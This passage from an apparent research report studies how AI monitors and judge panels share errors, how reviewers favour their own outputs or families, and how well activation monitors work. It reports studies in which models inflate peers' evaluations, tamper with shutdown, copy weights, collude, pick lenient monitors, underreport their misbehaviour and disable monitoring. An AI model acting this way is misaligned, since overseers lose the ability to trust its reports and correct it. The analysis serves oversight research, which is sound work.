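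A company can identify its own agents without waiting for these standards. Reid and colleagues say that existing technology can give each agent a permanent identity and link it to a responsible person. But there is still no way to make different vendors' identity systems work together, and no institution has clearly taken on that job.

### What the law asks of a deployer

The main US state laws on advanced AI regulate developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours.

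Neither law covers the software company, because it combines other developers' models and doesn't train one of that size. It has no duty under either law to test the team as a whole, keep a common log or report a failure that arises between agents. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model, which could alert the company to a major change, but not to a small update or a rerouted request.

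The EU AI Act goes further because it regulates how organisations use AI systems as well as how developers train models. Its strictest rules depend on a system's purpose, not on how many models it contains. If a company used a mixed team to screen job applicants, the system would normally count as high-risk. As the deployer, the company would have to arrange human oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the company built the system and used it under its own name, it could also count as the system's provider. It would then have to assess the risks of the whole system and make sure the system records events automatically.

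Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for uses such as recruitment until as late as December 2027. The Act has no separate rules for teams of agents. Fixing bugs in ordinary software is not one of its high-risk uses, so the Act would probably not require the company to keep a complete record of its team.

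## What shared errors cost an overseer

The software company will probably have one model check another's work, whichever of the four views it follows. The debate about mixing model families is mostly about how much the two overseers' errors overlap, but how often both miss the same backdoor also depends on how often each one errs.

### Two overseers

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful actions that the two overseers miss. Write E₁ = 1 when the first overseer misses an action and E₁ = 0 when it doesn't, and define E₂ in the same way for the other. The average of E₁ is p₁, and its standard deviation is √(p₁(1 − p₁)). The product E₁ × E₂ equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. A correlation is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, divided by both standard deviations:

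ρ = (FA − p₁p₂) / (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)))

Rearranging this gives:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the rest is what the overlap adds. The formula is exact for two overseers, regardless of why their errors correlate.

Suppose the company's first monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and its second misses 5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 adds 0.36 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 2.4 percentage points, for a total of about 2.9%, where 0.3 and 0.218 are the standard deviations of the two monitors' errors. The table shows what happens when the company changes one of the monitors.

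| First monitor misses | Second monitor misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.26 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Replacing the second monitor with an equally accurate but less correlated one cuts joint misses from 2.9% to 2.2%. If the replacement misses 8% instead of 5%, joint misses return to 2.9%. Halving the first monitor's error rate, with the correlation unchanged, would reduce joint misses slightly more than the equally accurate replacement does.

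If two monitors have error rates of 10% and 5%, false agreement can't exceed 5%, because they can't both miss a problem more often than the better one misses it. The correlation between their errors can't exceed about 0.69, since monitors with different error rates can't make identical errors. The weaker monitor catches 43% of what the better one misses at a correlation of 0.36 and 56% at 0.26. It would catch 90% if their errors were independent.

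### What a second family adds

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are averages from an experiment in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). Fifteen open-weight models judged whether claims were true. The models came from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J) and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, inferences from a text, questions about a passage and the sentiment of film reviews. The 15 models form 105 pairs, and because two models had no results for the film reviews, there were 498 combinations of a pair and a dataset.

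For each model, Gorbett and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on activations recorded just after the question "Is this claim true?" and a yes or no answer. A mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average activations for false claims to the average for true ones. A logistic probe, like the collusion probes described earlier, uses logistic regression. False agreement is the share of false claims that both models' probes classify as true.

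| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probes: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean probes: false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probes: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic probes: false agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With logistic probes, pairs of models from different families have less correlated errors but slightly more false agreement. Part of the reason is that two of the five families have only one model each, so those two models appear only in mixed pairs, and they are less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With mass-mean probes, it was still lower for mixed pairs (8.9%, against 9.8% for same-family pairs), but the difference was no longer significant among pairs of similar size.

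The benefit is small because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest comes from p₁p₂, which switching families doesn't reduce unless the new model is more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues call the benefit "largely illusory". That seems slightly harsh for mass-mean probes, where mixed pairs had about a tenth fewer joint errors. If an equally accurate model from another family costs the same, the company may as well use it, but should not expect much improvement. False agreement varies far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between same-family and mixed pairs on average.

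Picking the least correlated pair can increase false agreement. That pair had false agreement of 4.9% on the simple facts, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, and 12.8% on the questions about a passage, compared with 6.3%. Weak models make many scattered errors, so they can have a low correlation and still often fail together. Tieman and Markou avoided this problem by comparing their diverse groups with equally capable ones, and a deployer who uses their score needs to do the same.

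These experiments differ from monitoring an agent. The models gave quick verdicts on fixed claims with reasoning turned off, and none of the models was closed. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may correlate more when a model judges text that another model wrote.

### Probes make fewer errors, not more independent ones

Two models might reach the same wrong answer by different internal routes, in which case probes of their internals would disagree where their text agrees. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by comparing the probes with each model's own answer, measured by the probability it gave to "Yes".

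The models answered "Yes" too readily, and at their normal threshold two of them jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims. For a fairer comparison, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold until it accepted as many claims as its probe did.

| | Text answers | Mass-mean probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

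Nearly all of the improvement is in the first row. Probes erred less often, but their errors were slightly more correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for text answers. Logistic probes gave similar results, with 8.8% false agreement compared with 14.5% for text. The advantage also varied by type of question. Probes roughly halved false agreement on common misconceptions but made no difference on simple facts, and mass-mean probes did slightly worse than text on questions about a passage.

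The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples, and the models that gave text answers were not. A text monitor that reasons before it answers might close some of the gap. Gorbett and colleagues also paired probes with probes and text with text. The company would more likely pair a probe on its Qwen coder with a text monitor that reads everything, and the results don't show how much those two monitors' errors would overlap.

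### Finding shared errors without an answer key

The company can calculate false agreement only if it knows which claims are false or which fixes contain a backdoor, and in normal operation it doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking about opposites as a partial solution.

Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so even someone who can't compare the numbers can tell that an overseer is wrong to accept both. If two overseers both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement, which the researchers call the consistency floor.

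Suppose two overseers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check reveals a shared error. In the other four, both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent and would be correct if the two claims' truth values were swapped, so no check based only on the answers can distinguish this error from a correct judgment. The overseers falsely agree on 10% of the pairs, but the check can confirm this for only 6%.

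In the experiments, the check found between 71% and 98% of the false agreement between text answers, depending on the dataset, mostly because the models tended to say "Yes" to everything. It found 30–78% with the adjusted thresholds and 5–77% with probes. The worst case was mass-mean probes on questions about a passage, where the check found 5% of the false agreement and both probes had reversed the pair in 73% of cases. These probes were trained on both claims in each pair, which pushed them towards consistent answers. The check works worst on consistent overseers, which deployers would prefer to use.

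Gorbett and colleagues also calculated that, for the harder datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two text readers both accept is false. The check could confirm 2–11% of that.

The company could ask two monitors whether a fix lets users log in without a password, and separately whether it does not. If both monitors answer yes to both questions, they share a fault. But if both wrongly answer that the fix does not let users in, and do so consistently, the company can't detect the error from their answers. The guarantee also requires exactly one statement in each pair to be true. "This fix improves security" and "This fix weakens security" would not work, because a fix might do neither.

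Another option is to review the claims that both overseers accept with the least confidence. Ranking agreed claims by the less certain probe gave an AUROC of 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes. About 23% of the least certain 10% were false, compared with 10% of a random sample. Ranking by the models' own probabilities, which requires log-probabilities instead of activations, gave an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.69, depending on the dataset. A classifier trained on known shared errors reached 0.82 with mass-mean probes on familiar data but only 0.64 on new datasets. It did no better with both models' activations than with one model's.

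### How many votes a panel is worth

A deployer that doesn't trust two overseers may add more and take a vote. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the average of n judges has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. This is the formula Ross and colleagues used for traders, written differently. The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of effective votes:

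effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this calculation to nine models used as judges, drawn from seven families and including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.96, and even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

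Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench. The last column estimates how well the panel would have done if its members had erred independently on items of similar difficulty.

| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
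| Choosing a response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Weighting the votes by accuracy or combining them with a standard statistical method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Asking the judges to reason first raised their correlation to 0.456.

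Using models from different developers helped little here too. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Llama models 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 between models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603. Newer models from those two families plan the company's work and approve its fixes.

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, since Kohli needed the answer key to identify that judge. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. A deployer that can't test its judges is better off using a panel vote than picking one judge at random.

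Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three sentence datasets with 32 judges and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. That result came from marking each answer right or wrong. When they instead compared the panel's spread of answers with the spread among people, the judges were worth 2.3 to 6.5 randomly drawn human answers, depending on the dataset and the measure.

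### A panel that beat every member

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, report a different outcome from a similar panel. The Amazon researchers used it to check labels on 12,726 artificial product listings in four languages. The panel had 21 judges, made by running seven models from seven developers with three different prompts each. Each judge read a listing and a claim, such as that the laptop stand is silver, and answered "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown".

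Errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The within-family figure is for one model answering under different prompts, so it is weak evidence of how strongly errors would correlate between, say, two different Qwen models. Over all pairs the correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's 2.18. The panel still scored 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for its best member. Varying the family also helped more than varying the prompt. Three families with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one family with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

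The answer key is one likely reason for the better result. The program that generated the listings also labeled them. When the panel's majority agreed with a label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it as correct without further checks, and an expert decided only the remaining 11.1%. On the other 88.9%, the panel was always scored as right, and any single judge that disagreed with it was scored as wrong. The method also hides shared errors, because a mistake that most judges share with the program counts as a correct answer. The correlation of 0.36 may therefore be too low.

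An expert audited 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 3% of them, but none of the 100 unanimous ones. From this, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.37% of all accepted labels are wrong, or about 2.1% of the whole dataset. Correcting them would lower the panel's score to about 93.1%. The best judge would lose points where it had agreed with the panel and gain them where it had correctly disagreed. To match the panel, it would need to have been right on about three-quarters of the mislabeled listings. That is possible but seems unlikely, so the panel's lead is probably real, though perhaps smaller than it appears.

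Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and under Kohli's answer key a judge that picks a reasonable minority answer counts as wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. The judges also tended to see contradictions where people did not, and a vote can't correct a bias that most voters share. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation stayed high on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the panel also did worse than its best member on RewardBench, where the answers are clearer.

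Panels also commonly lose because their members differ in ability, and two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and found that, on average, a vote did 10 points worse than the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points worse on easier ones. When the models had similar accuracy, a mixed trio beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. But the product-labelling judges ranged widely in accuracy, from about 76% to 92%, so similar accuracy doesn't explain why their panel did well.

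### The same correlation can hide different failures

Two panels with the same correlation can also perform very differently. Chen shows that, with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail at once. They do not determine how often a majority vote is wrong either.

Say three judges answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each gets 20 wrong, and each pair shares 10 of those errors. Every pair then has an error correlation of 0.375, and the panel has 1.7 effective votes. The 10 shared errors could be on the same 10 questions for every pair, or on a different 10 for each pair.

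| Number of questions | Same ten for every pair | Different ten for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Majority vote wrong | 10 | 30 |

Voting halves the error rate of a single judge in the first panel but raises it from 20% to 30% in the second. Differences of this kind could make one panel more accurate than its individual members and another less accurate, even when both have about the same number of effective votes.

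The ranking reverses for monitors if any one of them can raise the alarm. If the judges were monitors and the errors were missed backdoors, the first panel would miss ten backdoors and the second would miss none. A deployer therefore has to decide how to combine the monitors' verdicts before it can say which panel is better.

Real models seem to all fail on the same problems more often than pairwise figures suggest. When Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, all of them failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it represents only 17 problems. The question format also made a large difference. At least one model correctly answered each question in a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, perhaps because some model will always guess right. When Chen removed the options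 from 79 questions of the same kind, all the models failed on the same ten. Finding a flaw in a bug fix is more like answering an open-ended question, unless the monitor only has to say yes or no.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that effective votes are a poor guide to which panel judges best. On RewardBench, a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had 1.41 effective votes, and its majority was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of 11 that added small open-weight models to leading ones had 3.83 effective votes but was right only 91.5% of the time. On 300 safety judgements, the larger panel was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

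Measured overlap can still help in choosing panel members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced one or two with less accurate ones. In every dataset, they found a swap that made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

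The company would do best to count its own monitors' joint misses directly rather than use the correlation. It can do this by planting flaws in some fixes and recording which ones every monitor accepts. This takes many test cases. If two monitors both missed 29 of 1,000 planted flaws, their true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 4%. That range is too wide to distinguish the 2.9% pair in the first example from the 2.2% pair.

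## Whether monitors spare their own family

The figures so far are for a reviewer assumed to be equally strict with every agent. If a Gemini reviewer missed 5% of the flaws in Qwen's code but 8% of the flaws in another Gemini agent's code, the company would have a reason to mix families even if all models' errors overlapped equally.

People who suspect monitors of favouring their own family often combine three separate claims: that a model prefers text it wrote, that it judges an action more leniently when the action appears to be its own, and that it protects other agents, especially those from its own family. Each claim has different evidence and needs a different remedy.

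### Do models prefer their own writing?

A model may often pick its own text simply because the text is good. Suppose Claude and GPT both write product descriptions, and each then chooses between a model's description and a person's. The table shows how often each picks the model's description.

| | Text by Claude | Text by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude picks it | 80% | 60% |
| GPT picks it | 70% | 50% |

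Claude picks its own text 80% of the time and GPT's 60% of the time. GPT also picks Claude's text more often than its own, by 70% to 50%, so Claude's text is probably better. Claude picks model-written text 10 points more often than GPT does, whichever model wrote it, so it is a more generous judge in general. To remove both effects, we can take the average rate at which the models pick their own text and subtract the average rate at which they pick each other's. This difference is the own-model premium, and it is zero here because both averages are 65%.

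Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, calculated this premium from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models described products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between those descriptions and human-written ones. The premium was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The combined premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. This is good evidence against a large premium, since the combined test had a 97% chance of detecting one of 5 points, but the test would often have missed a premium below about 3.4 points.

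The models did share a preference for model-written text. When choosing between texts about products, they picked the model-written one 26 to 59 points more often than people did. If the same is true of code reviews, a Gemini reviewer might give too much weight to any model's fluent explanation of a fix, and replacing it with Claude would not help.

Single comparisons can mislead because models are also sensitive to the order of the texts. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own product descriptions only 63% of the time, but in 72% of cases its choice depended on which text came first. When order didn't affect its choice, it picked its own 83% of the time.

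Żatuchin also reanalysed a question-answering experiment by Tan and colleagues, which suggests the opposite. Two GPT models and two Llama models each read a passage retrieved by a search and a passage written by a model. Their average bias towards the model-written passage was 0.595 when they had written it themselves, 0.555 when the other model in their family had, and 0.393 when a model from the other family had. They favoured text from their own family almost as much as their own text, but four models are too few to establish a family effect.

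A monitor may also approve its own family's work for reasons other than favouritism. A model may prefer a passage it wrote because the passage repeats what the model already treats as true. Similarly, a reviewer could approve a bug written by a model from its own family because it would have made the same mistake. Hiding the author's name would not prevent that shared error.

Style probably explains part of the remaining preference. Wataoka and colleagues, whom Żatuchin cites, found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is predictable to it. In other work that Żatuchin cites, rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. But quality and style may not explain everything. According to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), Spiliopoulou and colleagues used expert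 ratings to separate bias from quality, and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own families. Newer models may behave differently.

### Judging an action the model has just taken

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the model rated a code patch that appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other two formats, the model wrote a patch and rated it either in the same reply or when a user asked about it afterwards.

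Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, the models fixed real software bugs and rated how likely their fixes were to be correct. In another, the researchers hid comments in the code that instructed the model to write insecure code, and kept only the patches in which the model did so. Other tasks involved actions on a computer, such as responding to a phishing email or forwarding confidential documents.

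When the model rated its patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a failing patch outranked a working one in about 1 pair in 100. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 pairs in 100) when the model rated a patch later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when it rated the patch in the same reply that presented it. The model inflated its ratings mostly for failing patches, which are the ones a reviewer has to catch.

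In one of the security tests, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the instructions in the hidden comments. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting models reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

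Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. The bias was also weak or absent when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch, or a person's, where the model's own reply would normally be. The bias therefore seems to depend much more on the model somehow recognising its own answer than on the label.

A monitor can avoid this bias without coming from a different family. In new conversations, GPT-5 rated its own incorrect patches about as harshly as Claude Sonnet 4 rated them. That comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that a separate instance of GPT-5, with no memory of writing the patch, would have been as strict as a reviewer from another developer. That instance might still share more of GPT-5's blind spots than the other developer's model would.

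The result also affects how the company should test its monitors. Planting flaws in some fixes, as suggested earlier, works for testing a separate reviewer. But it would overstate how well a coder checks its own work, because the coder is most lenient with flaws it wrote itself and it didn't write the planted ones.

### Do agents protect each other?

Cassel and colleagues studied what they call welfare regard, a disposition to consider another model's interests for that model's own sake. They tested one model from each of five developers (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) in seven settings. In one, an automated reviewer insults a subagent, and the subagent's manager can comfort it. In another, an agent can spend time helping a stranger who is stuck on a proof. The experiments measure behaviour that looks like regard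 but don't identify its cause.

Claude showed such behaviour in 48% of cases when the other agent was a Claude model and in 36% when it was not. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated other Groks worse than other models. But there was little sign of a general rule across all five models.

| Behaviour | Towards the same model | Towards other models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts an insulted subagent | 37.0% | 32.0% | 0.62 |
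| Comforts or praises a struggling peer | 18.0% | 13.5% | 0.44 |
| Offers to help a struggling peer | 20.0% | 6.8% | 0.017 |
| Gives up funds for a coworker | 13.5% | 11.5% | 0.73 |
| Intervenes, as a monitor, to stop abuse | 63.3% | 60.8% | 0.59 |

Only the offers of help differ clearly, and the p-value for that difference rises to 0.12 after a correction for the seven tests Cassel and colleagues ran.

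The confound from the writing experiments appears here too. Gemini comforted Gemini subagents in 85% of episodes and other subagents in 35%, a gap of 50 points. But the other four models also comforted Gemini subagents more than the rest, by about 22 points on average. So nearly half of Gemini's apparent favouritism may come from how Gemini subagents behave or how other models regard them. The same correction does not account for the gap in Gemini's offers of help, which went to 60% of Gemini peers and 21% of others.

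Cassel and colleagues changed the labels to find out whether Claude was reacting to a name or to behaviour. Claude and another agent were buying supplies for the same department. The other agent needed $1,987 for its list, and Claude could transfer that much only by giving up something on its own list. The table shows how often Claude made the transfer, over 80 sessions for each combination.

| The other agent really was | Labelled as Claude | Labelled as GPT |
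|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 26.3% |

Claude's treatment of another model depended heavily on the label and hardly at all on which model it actually was. Claude did not treat a real Claude better when it was labeled as GPT, even though Claude and GPT behaved differently in the conversation. This is the best evidence that hiding models' names can reduce favoritism.

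Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for hiding names. When Claude gave money to agents labelled as Claude, it usually said it did so to maximise efficiency, and when it refused others, it usually said it was focusing on its task. When Cassel and colleagues repeated the Claude-to-Claude test with summaries of Claude's reasoning, only 10 of 40 sessions contained a statement that the other agent's identity had influenced the decision.

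The monitoring test is closest to the company's situation, but a larger repeat did not confirm the favouritism it first showed. A model watched an orchestrator insult a subagent and could either let the conversation continue or intervene, which would leave about 30 other conversations unreviewed. Claude first intervened 85% of the time for a subagent that shared its name and 63.3% for the others. In the larger repeat, the difference shrank to 2.7 points (95% interval −6.5 to 11.9). Some rates changed by as much as 35 points between identical runs, so small samples of this kind are unreliable.

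Even a solid result would not show that monitors spare relatives that misbehave, because the subagent in this test was the victim. A monitor that protects a relative from insults may still report it for planting a backdoor. Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown a link between regard for other models' welfare and collusion in current models.

### Protecting agents from shutdown

A study of "peer preservation" by researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, reported by Fortune (2026), comes closer to showing misconduct by the monitor. According to Cassel and colleagues, all eight leading models tested acted to save another model from shutdown, by inflating its evaluations, tampering with the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. The inflated evaluations matter most here, because a supervisor that gives them is no longer checking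 the other model's work.

Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) object to describing this as loyalty. The models may be imitating how people behave in the texts they learn from. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute told Wired that the models are "just doing weird things". The objection is reasonable as a point about the models' psychology, but an inflated evaluation is equally useless to the company whatever caused it.

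Researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford gave agents the job of supervising another system and switching it off if necessary. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence opposes switching off other AI agents"), citing the German newspaper Bild, reports that the agents tried to prevent their partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. Some tried to change the shutdown scripts, and one compared a shutdown that destroyed the other system's memory or identity to killing. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* ("AI agents sabotage their own shutdown and speak of murder") instead describes agents resisting their own shutdown, which would be a different problem. The 38.3% is also an overall rate, and finding out whether agents favour their own family would take separate rates for partners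 from the same family and from other families.

Models sometimes side with another developer's model, so a reviewer from a different family is not necessarily unsympathetic. In the study by Cassel and colleagues, Claude comforted GPT and Gemini subagents in 90% of episodes, more often than other Claudes (70%). As a monitor, Grok intervened at least 95% of the time, whatever the insulted subagent was named.

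Models from one family don't always support each other, either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents colluded almost at once when they had a private channel, and sabotaged each other when their instructions conflicted. For a company that runs several Claude agents, the channels and goals it gives them may matter more than their shared family.

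### Agents that choose their own monitor

A lenient reviewer does more damage if the agents can select it. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four open-weight models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to either an AI or a human monitor. The tasks gave the models chances to follow a misleading hint, use a leaked answer or tailor advice to a personal attribute such as age. GPT-5 then read each full session and judged which cases should have been reported.

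When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the cases that deserved it. When they had to use a monitoring tool or earned a reward for using it, they reported much more, but mostly minor or harmless behaviour. They never correctly reported a case that GPT-5 rated highly severe.

Most of the models preferred the AI monitor to the human. To find out why, Golchin and Wetter split the human monitor into a junior, a senior and a lead reviewer. The two DeepSeek models still preferred the AI, gpt-oss-120b mostly switched to the junior reviewer, and Kimi K2.6 did so in two of the three task types. Almost no reports went to the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models look for the most lenient monitor.

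That is plausible, but a junior reviewer's time is also cheaper. The tool descriptions did not mention cost, yet a model could have learned from human workplaces not to bother the most senior person with a minor problem. The models often rated their own misbehaviour as minor when GPT-5 did not, so they could have chosen a junior reviewer without trying to escape scrutiny. The result is bad for oversight under either explanation.

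The models could also turn monitoring off. In a further test, whichever tool a model chose first returned an error the first two times the model tried to use it. After these errors, with one AI monitor and one human monitor available, DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned monitoring off in 47% of runs, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never did.

Golchin and Wetter did not offer a choice between model families, so there is no evidence that the company's Claude planner would pick a Claude reviewer. Still, ordinary code should assign the reviews, even though it would be easy to leave that to the planner, which already assigns the work. No agent should have a tool that turns off its monitor.

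### Which reviewer to assign

The remedies work against different causes of leniency. Some entries in the table are inferences from these experiments, because nobody has tested every combination.

| Cause of leniency | Hide the author's name | Start a new conversation | Use another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is rating its own recent action | Little effect | Removes most of it | Works, but mainly because it also means a new conversation |
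| The reviewer favours a name | Should remove it | No effect | Depends on which names it favours |
| The reviewer favours a familiar style | Little effect; rewriting helps partly | No effect | Probably helps |
| The reviewer would make the same mistake | No effect | No effect | Helps a little |

The company's Gemini reviewer already checks Qwen's code in a separate conversation. The easiest remaining improvement is to remove model names from what the reviewer reads, including agents' names and any signatures in the code's change history. These should stay in the company's log.

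Hiding model names from the reviewer is more useful in a mixed team than in a uniform one. If every agent is a Claude, a reviewer that favours Claude is equally lenient with all of them, and the company can compensate by adjusting its alarm threshold. In a mixed team, the same reviewer might be strict with a Qwen coder and lenient with a Claude planner, so no single threshold would suit both.

The company could measure this by giving its reviewer flawed fixes labelled as Gemini's and similar ones labelled as Qwen's. If the reviewer missed 5% under one label and 8% under the other, the company would need about 1,050 fixes under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same fixes under both labels should reduce that number. None of the experiments above ran this test with sabotaged code, so the size of the effect in a real review is unknown.

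Until someone measures how lenient reviewers are towards models from their own family, that leniency is a weak reason to switch to a reviewer from another family. The company should not accept a reviewer that misses more flaws just to avoid favouritism, because running the review in a new conversation and hiding the name of the model being reviewed would probably remove most of it.

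## What is lost when activations and reasoning are hidden

Even an impartial reviewer cannot see the activations of the software company's three closed models, and it sees at most a summary of their reasoning. How much this matters depends on what the hidden material would add to the review, and on whether an open-weight model can provide a close substitute.

### Rereading a transcript with the same model

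A model's activations are lost when it finishes a task unless someone stores them. If the same model rereads the transcript later, it computes a new set. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that use the original activations with monitors that use new ones.

The monitors had to work out why a model gave its answer. In one task, the model read a forum post whose author asked whether they had behaved badly, and answered A for yes or B for no. The user hinted at an answer by giving their own opinion. In the other, an agent decided whether to accept a proposed code change. The researchers attached a note that a human reviewer had already approved the code, with an instruction to accept it.

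Oldfield and colleagues ran every case with and without the hint or note, and kept those in which the model gave the suggested answer. The monitor saw only the run with the hint or note and had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it. This is hard to predict from text alone, because the output is a single letter and the researchers had turned off written reasoning.

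Each monitor was the model itself plus a small set of trained weights. These weights were switched on after the model answered, when a new message asked whether the answer would have changed. Such a monitor can use everything the model stored while processing the earlier text, while a probe usually uses only a few layers. To check that the monitor used the model's activations, Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to them in some runs and subtracted it in others. The monitor could identify whether the vector had been added or subtracted, although the text contained no information about this.

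The table shows the AUROC for each source of information. The forum column gives the range over four models, two sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 4.

| What the prediction uses | Forum posts | Code changes, Qwen3-14B | Code changes, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96–0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Same text, after a system prompt calling it a replay | 0.95–0.97 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Same text, packed into one user message | 0.95–0.97 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
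| Paraphrased text | 0.87–0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
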